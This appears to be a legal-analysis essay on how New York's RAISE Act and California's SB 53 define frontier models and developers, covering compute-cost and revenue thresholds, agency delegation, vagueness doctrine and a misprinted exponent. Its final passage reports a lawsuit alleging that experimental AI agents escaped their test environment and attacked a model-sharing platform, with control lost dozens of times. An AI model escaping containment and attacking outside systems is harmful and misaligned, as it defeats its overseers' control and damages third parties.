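New York's first bill, which the State Senate printed in March 2025, largely followed California's formula for compute cost but specified prices in the United States. The version that both houses passed, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), made two more changes. It defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run", and it required the developer to use average "published" market prices.

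The commentary *RTFB* called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". The definition was clearer than California's because outsiders can look up published prices. But published prices are often higher than the prices large customers negotiate, so the change would have brought more models into the act.

The definition also combines two of Souter's meanings. "The cost incurred to pay for compute" suggests the developer's own spending, while the rest of the sentence requires market prices. If a cloud company had given Larch compute in exchange for shares, Larch could have argued that it incurred no cost, and that the word "incurred" would otherwise add nothing. The state would have answered that the definition prescribes a calculation, and that a developer could escape any spending test by arranging to receive compute instead of money. The state would probably have won, but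 the legislature could have avoided the argument by writing "the cost of compute" instead.

"Final training run" excludes failed attempts and experiments. Engineers use the phrase for the main successful run, but it literally means the last run in time, which for many models is reinforcement learning. The phrase is also narrower than the act's operations test, which applied to all the computing the model was "trained using". Suppose 15% of Larch's operations were for reinforcement learning and the published price was $2.20 an hour. All the computing would cost $111 million, but the main run alone would cost $94 million, which is below the threshold.

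The $5 million test applied to distilled models, which the act treated as frontier models if they were distilled from a frontier model and met the test. It counted only the cost of the computing used to train the smaller model. On Larch's chips at $2.50 an hour, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the main threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the $5 million figure as a minimum for any single frontier model. It was one in the March 2025 bill, but legislators moved the figure to the distillation clause before they passed the act.

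A third test limited "large developers" to companies that had trained a frontier model and had "spent" more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. If compute was counted at market prices, any company that had trained a full-size frontier model had already passed this test. Larch could have argued that this made the test redundant, so "spent" must mean the money it actually paid, which was only $81 million. But the test was not redundant, because it still affected companies that only distilled other companies' models. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the distillation clause was there so that New York's rules would apply to companies like the Chinese lab DeepSeek, but the act would have bound such a lab only once it had spent more than $100 million in total on qualifying models.

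### Why New York changed to revenue

California had already turned to a revenue threshold in SB 53. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million, which the committee attributed to opponents' concerns.

Governor Hochul of New York then proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with California's. In her approval message, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but she did not single out the cost formula (quoted in Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In her public statement, she welcomed "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The change therefore seems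 to have come from a wish to match California and from industry pressure, rather than from any finding that developers or officials could not calculate compute cost.

The two tests select different companies.

| Company | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with a $126 million model and $30 million in revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
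| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue that trains a model just over 10^26 operations for $96 million | Outside | Large frontier developer |
| Lab with $800 million in revenue that has spent $120 million distilling others' frontier models, each with far fewer than 10^26 operations | Large developer | Outside |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that many AI companies raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues. Because investment is not revenue, a startup could train one of the world's most capable models and owe only the lighter duties until it found enough customers. That is hard to justify if the duties exist because of what the model can do. However, revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply, and a figure from its accounts is easier to check than the average price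 of cloud computing.

### What the revenue test leaves open

The New York State Legislature copied California's revenue test, including its gaps.

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Neither act defines control. Suppose a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 40% of Larch, appoints two of its seven directors and can veto a sale. Federal securities rules treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, and on these facts Larch could argue that no outsider has that power. The state would point to the veto and to Larch's dependence on the cloud company's chips. The test can also cover companies with few resources of their own. If an investment fund controls both a small AI lab and a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales, the supermarkets' revenue makes the lab a large frontier developer.

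It is also unclear when the affiliation must exist. If a retailer with $10 billion in revenue buys Larch in March, a court could immediately add the retailer's revenue for the previous year to Larch's, or hold that the two companies were not affiliates in that year. The first reading fits the purpose better, since Larch now has a rich parent, but the second fits the past tense in the acts, which refer to the revenues a developer and its affiliates "had".

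The word **"gross"** rules out subtracting expenses, but accountants still disagree about which sales belong to whom. Suppose customers pay $550 million for Larch's models through another company's platform, which keeps 20% and passes $440 million to Larch. Which figure counts as Larch's gross revenue may depend on whether accounting rules treat Larch or the platform as the seller. Sales within a group raise a similar problem. If Larch sells $200 million of services to its parent, and the parent sells $350 million to outsiders, the two figures add up to $550 million, but consolidated accounts would show $350 million. A court would probably look to ordinary accounting standards, although neither act mentions them.

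*More on SB 53* points out that the test counts the whole company's revenue, not just revenue from AI, so the retailer in the table qualifies.

The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so if Larch earns $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2029. In New York it would need its disclosure statement on file that day, even though its accountants would probably still be working out its exact 2028 revenue. A company whose accounting year ends in June would have to recalculate its revenue for the calendar year.

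New York's new office for frontier AI can issue rules to implement the act, and it could use them to explain "control" and "gross revenues". SB 53 gives no California agency similar power, so companies there may have to wait for a lawsuit to settle what the terms mean.

Neither act adjusts the $500 million for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $372 million buys now, so the test will gradually cover companies that are smaller in real terms. SB 1047 had an adjustment clause, which makes it difficult to argue that California's legislators forgot to include one. A court would have no authority to add one.

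## Can an outdated threshold be changed without a new statute?

Inflation takes decades to distort a revenue test, but the computing threshold is going out of date within a few years. It is both too narrow and too broad, because developers now train some of the best models with fewer than 10^26 operations while the number of models above that figure keeps growing.

### Frontier models below the threshold

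On 4 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), a later clarification confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state acts also count. If the figure leaves out synthetic data, a model just below 10^26 on Anthropic's count might be above it on a state's.

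"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on the same post notes that the largest Claude models may well have used more. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California and New York, because one model above the threshold is enough. This would be true even if Anthropic retired that model, since the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one.

But most of the duties apply to particular models. National Law Review explains that California requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes incident reports and risk summaries that also concern the developer's "frontier models". Suppose Larch now has revenues of $600 million, an old model that it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a newer, more capable one that it trained with only 8 × 10^25.

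| Duty or protection | Effect on Larch's newer model |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Larch must have one, but it need only cover frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Not required |
| Send California summaries of risks from internal use | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Not required; California encourages a report |
| File a disclosure statement in New York | Larch must file because of the old model |
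| Protection for employees who report catastrophic risk in California | Probably none if only the newer model is dangerous |

Larch could choose to include the newer model in its framework. An attorney general might then enforce that promise, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes.

Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company, but if other laboratories have become as efficient, the acts may now miss many of the most widely used models.

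### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Test | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
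| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

They projected that the computing available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, split among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of sizes received about ten times as much computing in total as the range below it, so each range held roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, but the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays about the same.

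The forecast has weaknesses. Kumar and Manning relied on a database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones and so tends to lower the count, but also includes models from companies that neither Europe nor the United States would regulate. Its computing figures are mostly outside estimates, and if those are too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the database suggests. A later Epoch AI projection, which Maldonado cites, gives a count of the same order, with roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, rising to more than 200 by 2030.

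The number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company may release several. The $500 million revenue test will also exempt most newcomers from the heaviest duties.

### Why a court is unlikely to move the number

SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". An attorney general who wanted to reach Larch's newer model could cite this as a clear statement of purpose, but the same provision leaves the updating to the Legislature.

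In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a family lost its mining claims by filing one day late. Federal law required an annual filing "prior to December 31", and the Lockes filed on 31 December. They said that a government employee had told them this would be in time. The Supreme Court enforced the date as written, though many readers would guess that Congress meant the end of the year. Justice Marshall reasoned that any deadline is arbitrary for people who just miss it, and that a court had no sound way to find a different date that Congress would have preferred.

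A judge asked to lower the 10^26 threshold would have the same difficulty. The purpose of SB 53 does not show whether the right figure is 8 × 10^25, 10^25 or something else. The California court that read "and" as "or" in the insanity test had an older test to restore, but there is no older threshold for frontier models. Larch would also have had no warning before it faced a fine. The judges in the telephone tax cases and *Cargill* left updating technical definitions to Congress.

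### Who may change the figure

One way to correct the threshold in the EU AI Act without new legislation is for the Commission to amend it by a delegated act, a rule that it makes under a power in an EU law. Maldonado notes that the Act names algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period, and can also revoke the power. The EU treaties allow such delegation only for non-essential parts of a law. The operations threshold should qualify, because the underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that it does.

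The Commission can also correct errors one model at a time, through the rebuttable presumption and its power to designate models below the threshold. These case-by-case decisions are more accurate than a fixed rule, but each takes time and evidence, and a developer close to the threshold can't be sure of the result before training the model.

California's SB 1047 would have let an agency change the operations figure. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations every year from 2027 to update the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figure would have stayed in force until it acted.

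The version of SB 53 before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 similarly let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. By September, the committee's analysis described only guidance from the Department of Technology to the Legislature. An agency that now claimed an implied power to change the definition would have to explain why lawmakers had removed an express one.

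The department must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the duty as annual with no end date. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the purposes of the act allow. It stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it can still consider the disclosure because the act requires it to assess recent evidence.

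Recommendations do not change the law until the Legislature passes a bill. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a new California statute usually takes effect the following January, and that an urgency clause, which makes it take effect sooner, needs a two-thirds vote. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally not change the law before January 2028. If the computing used for the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, those runs will be four times larger by then.

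According to the commentary *RTFB*, AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower California's threshold to 10^25, which would cover Larch's newer model. In November, the Governor of California had announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those recommendations also need legislation, because a governor cannot rewrite a statutory definition by executive order.

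A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets a default threshold and lets a commission adjust it. One of its alternative size tests is training with more than 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". The power to adjust would matter more in an initiative than in an ordinary statute, because California's constitution bars the Legislature from amending a voter-approved law without another vote of the people, unless the law itself permits it. But the "or" is ambiguous. If the commission raised the threshold to 10^27, a company that had used 5 × 10^26 operations would be below the new figure but above the old one. Read literally, the test could cover any company that exceeds either figure, so the commission could lower the threshold but never raise it. A court would probably reject that reading, since "adjusted"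 implies that the new figure replaces the old one.

The federal proposals of late 2026 focus less on defining the covered models than on what a regulator could do with them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". An agency with that power could adapt its requirements as the technology changed, but only for models the statute covers. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

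### What *Loper Bright* means for an agency's reading

If Congress adopted the House draft's figure of 10^26 and the Commerce Department issued a rule treating models above 10^25 as frontier models, a court would strike the rule down because it contradicts the statute's text. The result would have been the same before 2024, because federal courts then deferred to agencies only on unclear provisions.

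*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed how courts treat unclear statutes. Herring fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for observers the government placed on their boats, and the statute did not settle whether they had to pay. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court would have accepted any reasonable answer from the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must find the best reading themselves, though an agency's expertise may help persuade them. If a federal act copied SB 53's undefined phrase "material modifications", a court could consider an agency's rule on which modifications count but would not have to follow it.

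Roberts made an exception for express delegations. Congress may authorise an agency to define a particular term, and the court then checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned properly. His examples include the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts certain home companions from its wage rules "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations". If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more operations than a number the Secretary of Commerce sets by regulation, the Secretary would have that kind of power.

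The same labour act gives an example of such a power applied to a number that needs updating. It exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay and lets the Labor Department define those words. The department has long required a minimum salary for the exemption. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), decided after *Loper Bright*, a restaurant owner argued that the department could not set a minimum because the statute mentioned only job duties. The Fifth Circuit upheld the minimum, then $684 a week, reasoning that the power to define the terms included the power to add a reasonable limit.

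Two months later a federal judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that would have raised the minimum to $1,128 a week and updated it automatically every three years. He reasoned that a minimum that high would make salary more important than job duties, even though Congress had named duties. An agency with power to define "frontier model" might face a similar limit. If it set a threshold low enough to include hundreds of ordinary models, a developer could argue that the word "frontier" no longer had any effect.

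### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, federal courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables.

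An agency that used an old law on trade or national security to require a licence for every advanced AI model would probably fail this test. Express delegation makes the objection much weaker, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it in *Mayfield*. If Congress enacted the SAFE draft, a challenger could also hardly say that Congress had been silent about limits on AI development. The doctrine might still matter if an agency used a power to "update" a figure to lower it from 10^26 to 10^22, because "update" suggests routine maintenance and would be weak support for regulating a whole industry.

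Congress must also give the agency a principle to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme even though the statute set no dollar limit on what the agency could collect. The Court held that the statute's other instructions gave enough guidance. A statute that lets an agency set an operations threshold therefore probably does not need a minimum or maximum figure, but stating an aim, such as covering the most capable models, would make it safer from legal challenge.

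### Delegation in state law

State courts follow their own rules when they review state agencies. In California, *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) distinguishes between a rule an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power and its opinion of what a statute means. A court upholds the rule if it is within that power and reasonably necessary to the law's purpose, but gives the opinion only as much weight as it deserves. Like the federal position after *Loper Bright*, this favours express delegation.

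California's Legislature may delegate the setting of a threshold if it settles the basic policy itself and provides safeguards against abuse. The threshold may even depend on what outsiders do. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), residents of Alhambra proposed an ordinance that would pay the city's firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and county paid theirs. The state's Supreme Court rejected the objection that this gave Los Angeles the power to make Alhambra's law. Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters whatever wages it set, and the court saw this as a safeguard against abuse of its influence. A threshold tied to the largest training run would have a similar safeguard. A laboratory could raise the threshold and exempt its smaller rivals by training an enormous model, but nobody would spend that much for that reason alone.

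New York's courts are stricter with agencies that make policy on their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had balanced social and economic interests that the legislature had repeatedly failed to reconcile. If New York's frontier-AI office replaced 10^26 with another number under its power to implement the act, it would be in a weaker legal position than the health council, because it would be changing a choice that legislators had already made.

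### The case for a fixed number and the case for a flexible one

With a fixed number, a company knows whether its planned model will be covered before it reserves any chips, which matters when a training run takes months and costs over $100 million. This need for advance notice is a decisive argument against a court changing the number after the fact. It is a much weaker argument against a regulation that an agency publishes a year in advance and applies only to later training runs, since the company would get the same warning.

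Fixed numbers are also easier for states to share. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns of a patchwork if more states write their own definitions. It cites a Michigan bill based on spending rather than operations, which covers any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. California, New York and Illinois now have matching definitions, but these might soon diverge if an agency in each state could adjust the figure. Having a single federal agency adjust it would avoid that problem.

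The executive can also quickly remove a threshold it has set. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that placed requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A statutory threshold is much harder to remove, and people who fear that industry will lobby a small agency to quietly raise the number may prefer an outdated one in statute.

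The argument for flexibility is that a fixed threshold can cover the wrong models. Regulators who prepare to supervise 15 new models a year may have to deal with 80 or 200, while some of the most capable models fall outside the law. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold would keep the number of regulated models stable, but companies would have to know the size of the largest training run, which laboratories often keep secret. Kaplan's statement about public estimates suggests that outsiders would estimate it wrongly. An agency could collect the totals in confidence and publish one figure each year, which would give companies notice of the threshold but add another reporting duty.

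Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would measure what legislators care about and treat Larch's two models according to what they can do. But nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it, and California's department must aim for definitions that let companies know early whether the law covers them. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use it to set voluntary limits on their progress. Loss tracks ability more closely than an operations count does, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A developer can only forecast loss before a run, so it would also be a poor basis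 for a duty that begins on the first day of training.

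## What happens if a definition is unclear or misprinted?

Until a legislature amends a definition, judges have to apply the enacted words, including any gaps and printing mistakes. The gap on synthetic data matters to Larch, which is over the state threshold only if the computing that produced its data counts. A judge could adopt the narrower reading, resolve the doubt in Larch's favour because the law imposes fines, or refuse to enforce the definition, which courts rarely do.

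### Narrowing the words instead of striking them down

Jeffrey Skilling was chief executive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that defines fraud to include a scheme to deprive someone of the "intangible right of honest services". Skilling argued that nobody could tell what those words covered. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court kept the definition but limited it to bribes and kickbacks, the subject of most of the earlier decisions that Congress had wanted the definition to revive. Skilling had taken neither, so the definition did not cover his conduct. Three justices thought the majority had written a new law and would have held the definition too vague to support his conviction.

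A court could treat "other material modifications" in the frontier-model acts the same way. Courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things similar to the listed items, which would exclude writing synthetic data. On that reading, Larch stays below the threshold and the definition survives.

Federal judges have less freedom to narrow a state law, because only the state's own courts can settle what it means. A federal judge may still read the law narrowly if its words readily allow it. Federal appeals courts can ask the highest court of California or New York what that state's law means, but federal trial judges cannot.

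### Lenity and civil fines

Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, but the frontier-model acts impose only civil fines. Even in criminal cases the ambiguity must be serious, and the *Pulsifer* majority found none serious enough to apply the rule.

Lenity does apply in civil cases when the same words also define a crime. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the government tried to deport a man for drunk driving, which it argued was a "crime of violence" under a definition that criminal courts also used. The Supreme Court wrote that the words must mean the same thing in both kinds of case, so any ambiguity would have favoured him. Larch can't use this argument today, but it could if a legislature used the definition of "frontier model" in a new criminal offence.

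The law is less settled for purely civil penalties. Alexandru Bittner failed to report his foreign bank accounts on time for five years, and the maximum penalty was $10,000 for each violation that was not wilful. The government counted 272 violations, one per account for each year, and demanded $2.72 million. Bittner counted five late reports, for a total of $50,000. The Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four in *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Justice Gorsuch added that courts should read penalty laws strictly against the government, but only Justice Jackson joined that part of his opinion.

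California precedent supports both sides. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a case about daily penalties for landlords who cut off tenants' utilities, the state's Supreme Court wrote that courts should ordinarily read an ambiguous penalty provision in favour of the person who would pay. But in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead leaching from faucets into tap water, the court held that the water in a faucet was a "source of drinking water" under an anti-pollution law with civil penalties. It wrote that courts generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public. SB 53 looks more like the anti-pollution law, since its findings are about protecting the public from catastrophic risks. Larch could cite *Hale*, but probably only as a tiebreaker.

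### When a definition is too vague to enforce

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids or requires, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts require more clarity in some kinds of law than in others.

The leading case on business regulation is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes challenged the ordinance before the village enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and said that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic rules, because businesses can be expected to read the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more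 vagueness when the penalty is civil, or when the law punishes only people who act knowingly. They demand the most clarity from laws that might discourage protected speech. A business that challenges an economic rule as a whole must show that the rule is vague in every application, and the shop could not, because the ordinance plainly covered the clips.

Most of these considerations favour the frontier-model acts, which impose civil fines on large companies with legal departments. New York's power to clarify the terms by regulation also helps. A developer would reply that a court should apply the strictest version of the test because both acts compel speech by requiring developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports.

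The threshold itself would probably survive even that. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished between a law that leaves unclear which fact matters and a law that names a fact that is hard to prove. If two experts disagree about what share of peak speed Larch's chips reached, the difficulty is one of proof. The question of whether synthetic data counts is about which fact matters, but a court would normally settle it by interpretation rather than throw out a definition whose main meaning is clear.

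Courts sometimes strike down an unclear definition. Federal law imposed a 15-year minimum sentence on some gun offenders with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition named certain crimes, such as burglary and arson, and ended with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough. After repeatedly trying to interpret these words, the Supreme Court held them void for vagueness in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court stressed that a standard such as "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when a court applies it to what somebody actually did. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is therefore safer, since it concerns a particular developer's model and includes figures for deaths and damage.

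### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most informative ruling so far on vagueness in an AI statute concerns AB 2013, California's training-data law, which requires a "high-level" summary covering twelve topics. In January 2026, xAI asked the federal court for the Central District of California to block enforcement of the law against it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law takes the company's trade secrets and compels speech, and that its terms are too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion in March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasons.

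| Disputed words | xAI's objection | Judge Bernal's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "High-level summary" | It could mean 100 words or 100 pages | A precise list of topics follows the phrase |
| "Dataset" and "data point" | They could mean each byte or the whole internet | xAI uses "dataset" with ease and did not allege that the industry finds it ambiguous |
| "Including, but not limited to" | A developer cannot know what else to include | A law with no list at all can be clear enough, so an open list probably is too |
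| Data used to "train" and data "used in the development" | Developers use far more datasets in development than in training | Undecided; needs evidence of legislative intent and industry usage |
| Systems licensed from others | The law may or may not cover them | xAI did not allege that it has any |

Some of xAI's objections have force. Like xAI, the institute LawAI observes that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. The judge's first answer does not fully meet this objection, because the list of topics shows a developer what to write about but not how much. The House drafters warn against the phrase "including, but not limited to", and here it gave xAI an argument that "including" alone would have weakened.

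xAI had to show that it would probably win, and the judge found the evidence too thin for that, but he did not hold that the law is clear. He also treated the vagueness complaint as being about xAI's own situation, although the motion had attacked the law as a whole, so xAI could not rely on problems that other developers might have. On free speech, he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but that was not enough. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

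A company's own use of a statute's terms can evidently defeat its claim that the statute is vague. A leading laboratory would therefore find it hard to argue that it cannot understand SB 53. xAI's motion cites the frontier AI framework that the company published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

Other challenges to AI laws have involved different questions. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain AI-generated election content that the state considered false or misleading. In August 2025, a federal judge in the Eastern District of California ruled against the law because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide what content the law's definition covered. The state appealed, and the law firm Cahill (2026) filed a platform's brief in March that defends the ruling on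 that ground. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI act in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. Colorado replaced that act the same year, so a court is unlikely to rule on its original definitions.

### Cutting out the bad part

A court that finds one part of a statute invalid usually removes that part and enforces the rest, which lawyers call severance. In *Johnson* the Supreme Court removed only the final words of the definition, so burglary and arson still counted as violent felonies.

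Severance can leave successful challengers without the relief they sought. In 2015 Congress exempted calls that collect government-backed debts from the ban on robocalls to cell phones. Political consultants argued that this favoured debt-collection calls over theirs, and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but removed only the exemption and left the ban in place. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. If a court held that exemption unlawful, it would probably apply the act to the universities too, rather than free developers from it.

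The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes a severability clause, which confines any ruling of invalidity to the part "directly involved in the controversy". New York's courts give such clauses weight but still ask what the legislature would have wanted, a test that Judge Cardozo stated in 1920. They could remove "or other material modifications" and leave a workable definition, but they could not sensibly remove the definition of "frontier model", because nearly every duty in the act uses the term, which would be vaguer without a definition.

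Challengers can try to use this to bring down a whole statute. The trade association NetChoice (2025) did so in its appeal brief on California's design code for children's online services. It defended a ruling that provisions already held invalid could not be separated from the rest of the law, and it argued that the code's limits on the use of children's information were vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld part of the injunction against the code and vacated part (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). The code is not an AI law, but the frontier-model acts would face the same argument if a court held one of their main provisions invalid.

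### The misprinted exponent

The New York threshold appears in at least four forms:

| Text | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 10º26 | The legislature's prints of the 2025 act and of the 2026 amendment |
| 10^26 | The Senate's online code |
| 10°26 | A National Law Review article |
| 1026 | A copy of the Wikipedia article on the act |

The official bill print reads "10º26", with the raised circle that Spanish and Portuguese use for ordinal numbers such as "tenth". The same character appears in the New York State Senate's original 2025 print and in the Assembly's version of the amendment, published by the New York State Legislature, so the error is not limited to one document. The printing software probably could not handle a caret or a superscript. The online code in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has "10^26", as does Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*,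 a copy checked in November 2026. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) has a degree sign instead of the ordinal mark, and the Wikipedia copy has no superscript at all.

A website does not settle what the legislature enacted. Counsel Stack's *New York § 70-B* (2026) reproduces the rule that lets courts accept certain printed laws as evidence, including certified copies of the law as printed at the direction of the legislature's leaders. If the certified copy has a caret, there is no mistake to correct. If it repeats the circle, which is likely given the bill prints, a developer could argue that the act contains no threshold.

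Courts can correct an obvious misprint under the doctrine of scrivener's error. *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993) concerned the quotation marks in a 1916 act that let national banks in small towns sell insurance. The marks seemed to place that permission inside an older section. Congress rewrote the older section in 1918 and left that part out, so a federal appeals court concluded that Congress had repealed the permission. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Souter found overwhelming evidence in the 1916 act's structure and subject matter that the quotation marks were misplaced, and he read the act as if they were in the right place.

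Courts won't correct every apparent drafting error, as *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004) shows. In 1994 Congress removed the words "or to the debtor's attorney" from a list of people whom a bankruptcy court could pay from the debtor's assets. The deletion looked accidental because it left the sentence missing an "or" and with a stray reference to attorneys later on. The Supreme Court still refused to let a debtor's lawyer be paid from those assets, because the awkward sentence had a plain meaning that produced a sensible result. It left any mistake for Congress to fix.

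Federal appeals courts have disagreed about a mistake closer to New York's. A 2005 class action law allowed appeals from certain orders if a party applied "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this required parties to wait a week and set no deadline. The Ninth Circuit read "less" as "more" in 2006. The Seventh Circuit refused to do so in 2008, and Congress corrected the text the next year.

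The literal text in *Lamie* and in the class-action act was odd but usable. "10º26 operations" is not a quantity as written, so a court that restored the exponent would not be overriding a rule the legislature wrote. There is also strong evidence of the intended figure. California's matching definition, the Senate's online code and law firms such as Morrison Foerster all give 10^26, and the governor sought the amendment to match California. Reading the number as 1,026 would produce a real quantity, but a phone performs that many operations in a tiny fraction of a second, so every foundation model would be a frontier model. No developer could plausibly claim that the misprint had misled it.

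Another apparent slip in the amendment is harder to correct. The penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement applies to any person who operates "a large frontier model". The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". A company with 100 days of missed filings could argue that it owes nothing because no such thing exists, or that "large" must mean a size above 10^26. The state has a good answer, which is that the penalty covers only a filing "required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. But these words, unlike the circle, make grammatical sense, so a judge who followed *Lamie* closely would have more reason to hesitate before correcting them.

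### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

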